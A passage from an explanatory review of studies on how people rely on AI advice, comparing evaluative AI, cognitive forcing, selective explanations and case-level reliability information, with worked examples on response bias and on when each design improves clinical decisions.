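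Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found another possible benefit. They asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Evaluative AI and recommendations led to the same accuracy, but evaluative AI took 48.5 seconds per decision and recommendations 28.9. The difference was in how much evidence people needed before saying yes, which Benk and Miller calculated like this:

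$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

*H* is how often people say yes when the theme is present, *F* is how often they say yes when it is absent, and *Z* converts each rate to a standard normal score. A lower *c* means a person needs less evidence to say yes. Someone who says yes to 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a *c* of about 0. Someone who says yes to 84% and 50% has a *c* of about −0.5. With equal numbers of real and false themes, they are right 69% and 67% of the time, but the second person raises many more false alarms.

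Recommendations lowered *c*, with or without explanations, while evaluative AI left it close to the level of people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, people without AI were strongly inclined to say no, so the shift brought responses closer to neutral. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. Being readier to say yes could lead a forensic analyst to accuse an innocent person, but in cancer screening a few more false alarms may be acceptable if fewer tumours are missed.

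The threshold also fell in a group that had both a recommendation and interactive tools for exploring other interpretations. The evaluative chatbot from He and colleagues also kept the recommendation, and it did not change reliance. Any benefit of evaluative AI seems to depend on leaving out the recommendation.

### Explanations shaped by the user

Lai and colleagues (2023) proposed selective explanations. People indicate the considerations they find relevant in a small sample of cases, and the system then shows the model's reasons that match. In their experiments, this reduced over-reliance and improved people's opinion of the AI. But part of the benefit came from the act of giving input, which may work as a mild form of cognitive forcing. Kornowicz cites the same work as evidence that explanations can slow people down.

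A selective explanation might leave out a reason that would have made the user reject the prediction. For example, no radiologist would list the hospital's printed label as a relevant part of a chest X-ray, so the explanation might omit the label even if the model relied on it. An "everything else" bar, like the one for the heart model's first screen, would at least show the radiologist that something was missing.

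### Reliability on similar cases

A doctor who can't verify a prediction may still learn which kinds of patient the model gets wrong. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend that clinical software help doctors do this, based on an experiment with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. Showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, though participants did not report understanding the system any better.

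The article is about physicians, but in the experiment, first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted people's incomes. The AI was right 80% of the time. A second model, trained on the AI's mistakes, identified the kinds of case where the AI was likely to be wrong. The finding about overall accuracy is less certain than the later article suggests. In published notes on the original paper, *Behzad et al. 2025*, a reader describes every kind of performance information as helpful to some degree.

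Local accuracy figures can help people more than an overall one. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of straightforward cases, which make up 70% of the total, and on 45% of the rest, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. A person who is right 65% of the time on both kinds of case, and knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the AI, and will be right 80% of the time. If she knows the AI's accuracy on each kind and can tell them apart, she can follow it on the straightforward cases and use her own judgement on the rest, and will be right 86% of the time.

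In Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), 225 people detected fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds with an AI's help. Descriptions of how the AI performed on different groups of cases made people more accurate, both by helping them spot its failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were. Studies have not shown this second benefit for cognitive forcing or evaluative AI.

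Showing the AI's confidence is easier, but it may not be enough to help people reject wrong advice. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence warning to the explanation made no significant difference.

Case-level figures need enough past cases with known outcomes, and the data must record whatever makes the model fail. The doctor could not get a warning from the heart model about patients on beta-blockers, because the model's data doesn't include medication.

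### Clinicians and language model assistants

Few of these designs have been properly tested with clinicians. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates evaluative AI for diagnosing skin cancer but does not test it on doctors. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who read scans before seeing the AI's advice made less use of that advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Forcing may therefore have greater drawbacks for experts than it did for people judging photographs of meals.

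*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested doctors on a diagnosis task, with 20 per condition. Without advice, they were right 74% of the time. The system showed reasons for its recommendation when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across this task and a science quiz for lay people, the approach reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The 38% figure is the best result from several small groups, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

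Language model assistants make the problem harder because people can get a fluent answer without looking at any evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts much less often and did worse. In another experiment, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer. Both used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that gives people less reason to check.

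### Choosing between the designs

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Design | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting good advice | Time | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that people can verify | Less often, if the task is hard and checking is easy | Unclear | Saves time if checking is quicker than doing the task | People valued explanations more when they were easy to understand |
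| Cognitive forcing | 64% to 48% | Probably slightly more often | Up to 30 seconds per case | More complex |
| Evaluative AI | 74% to 53% in one test | 18% to 24% in the same test | From no extra time to 20 seconds per case | No extra mental load in Kornowicz's test |
| Selective explanations | Less often | Unclear | Probably longer | Better opinion of the AI |
| Reliability on similar cases | Less often | Less often where the AI is better than the person | Unclear | No greater sense of understanding |

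Whether a design is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a model is right about 90 houses out of 100 and people behave as they did in Le and colleagues' experiment, evaluative AI would stop them from agreeing with about two wrong predictions but lead them to reject about six more correct ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, evaluative AI can improve decisions overall only when the model is right less than about 76% of the time. For cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 79%. Many medical models are more accurate than that, so applying either design to every patient could do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

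A hospital could instead use these designs only where the model is weak. The doctor would see the recommendation immediately for most patients, but would have to make her own diagnosis first for the kinds of patient the model often gets wrong. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) that tested a similar approach. The system always showed its explanation but gave a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right about that case. People thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice.
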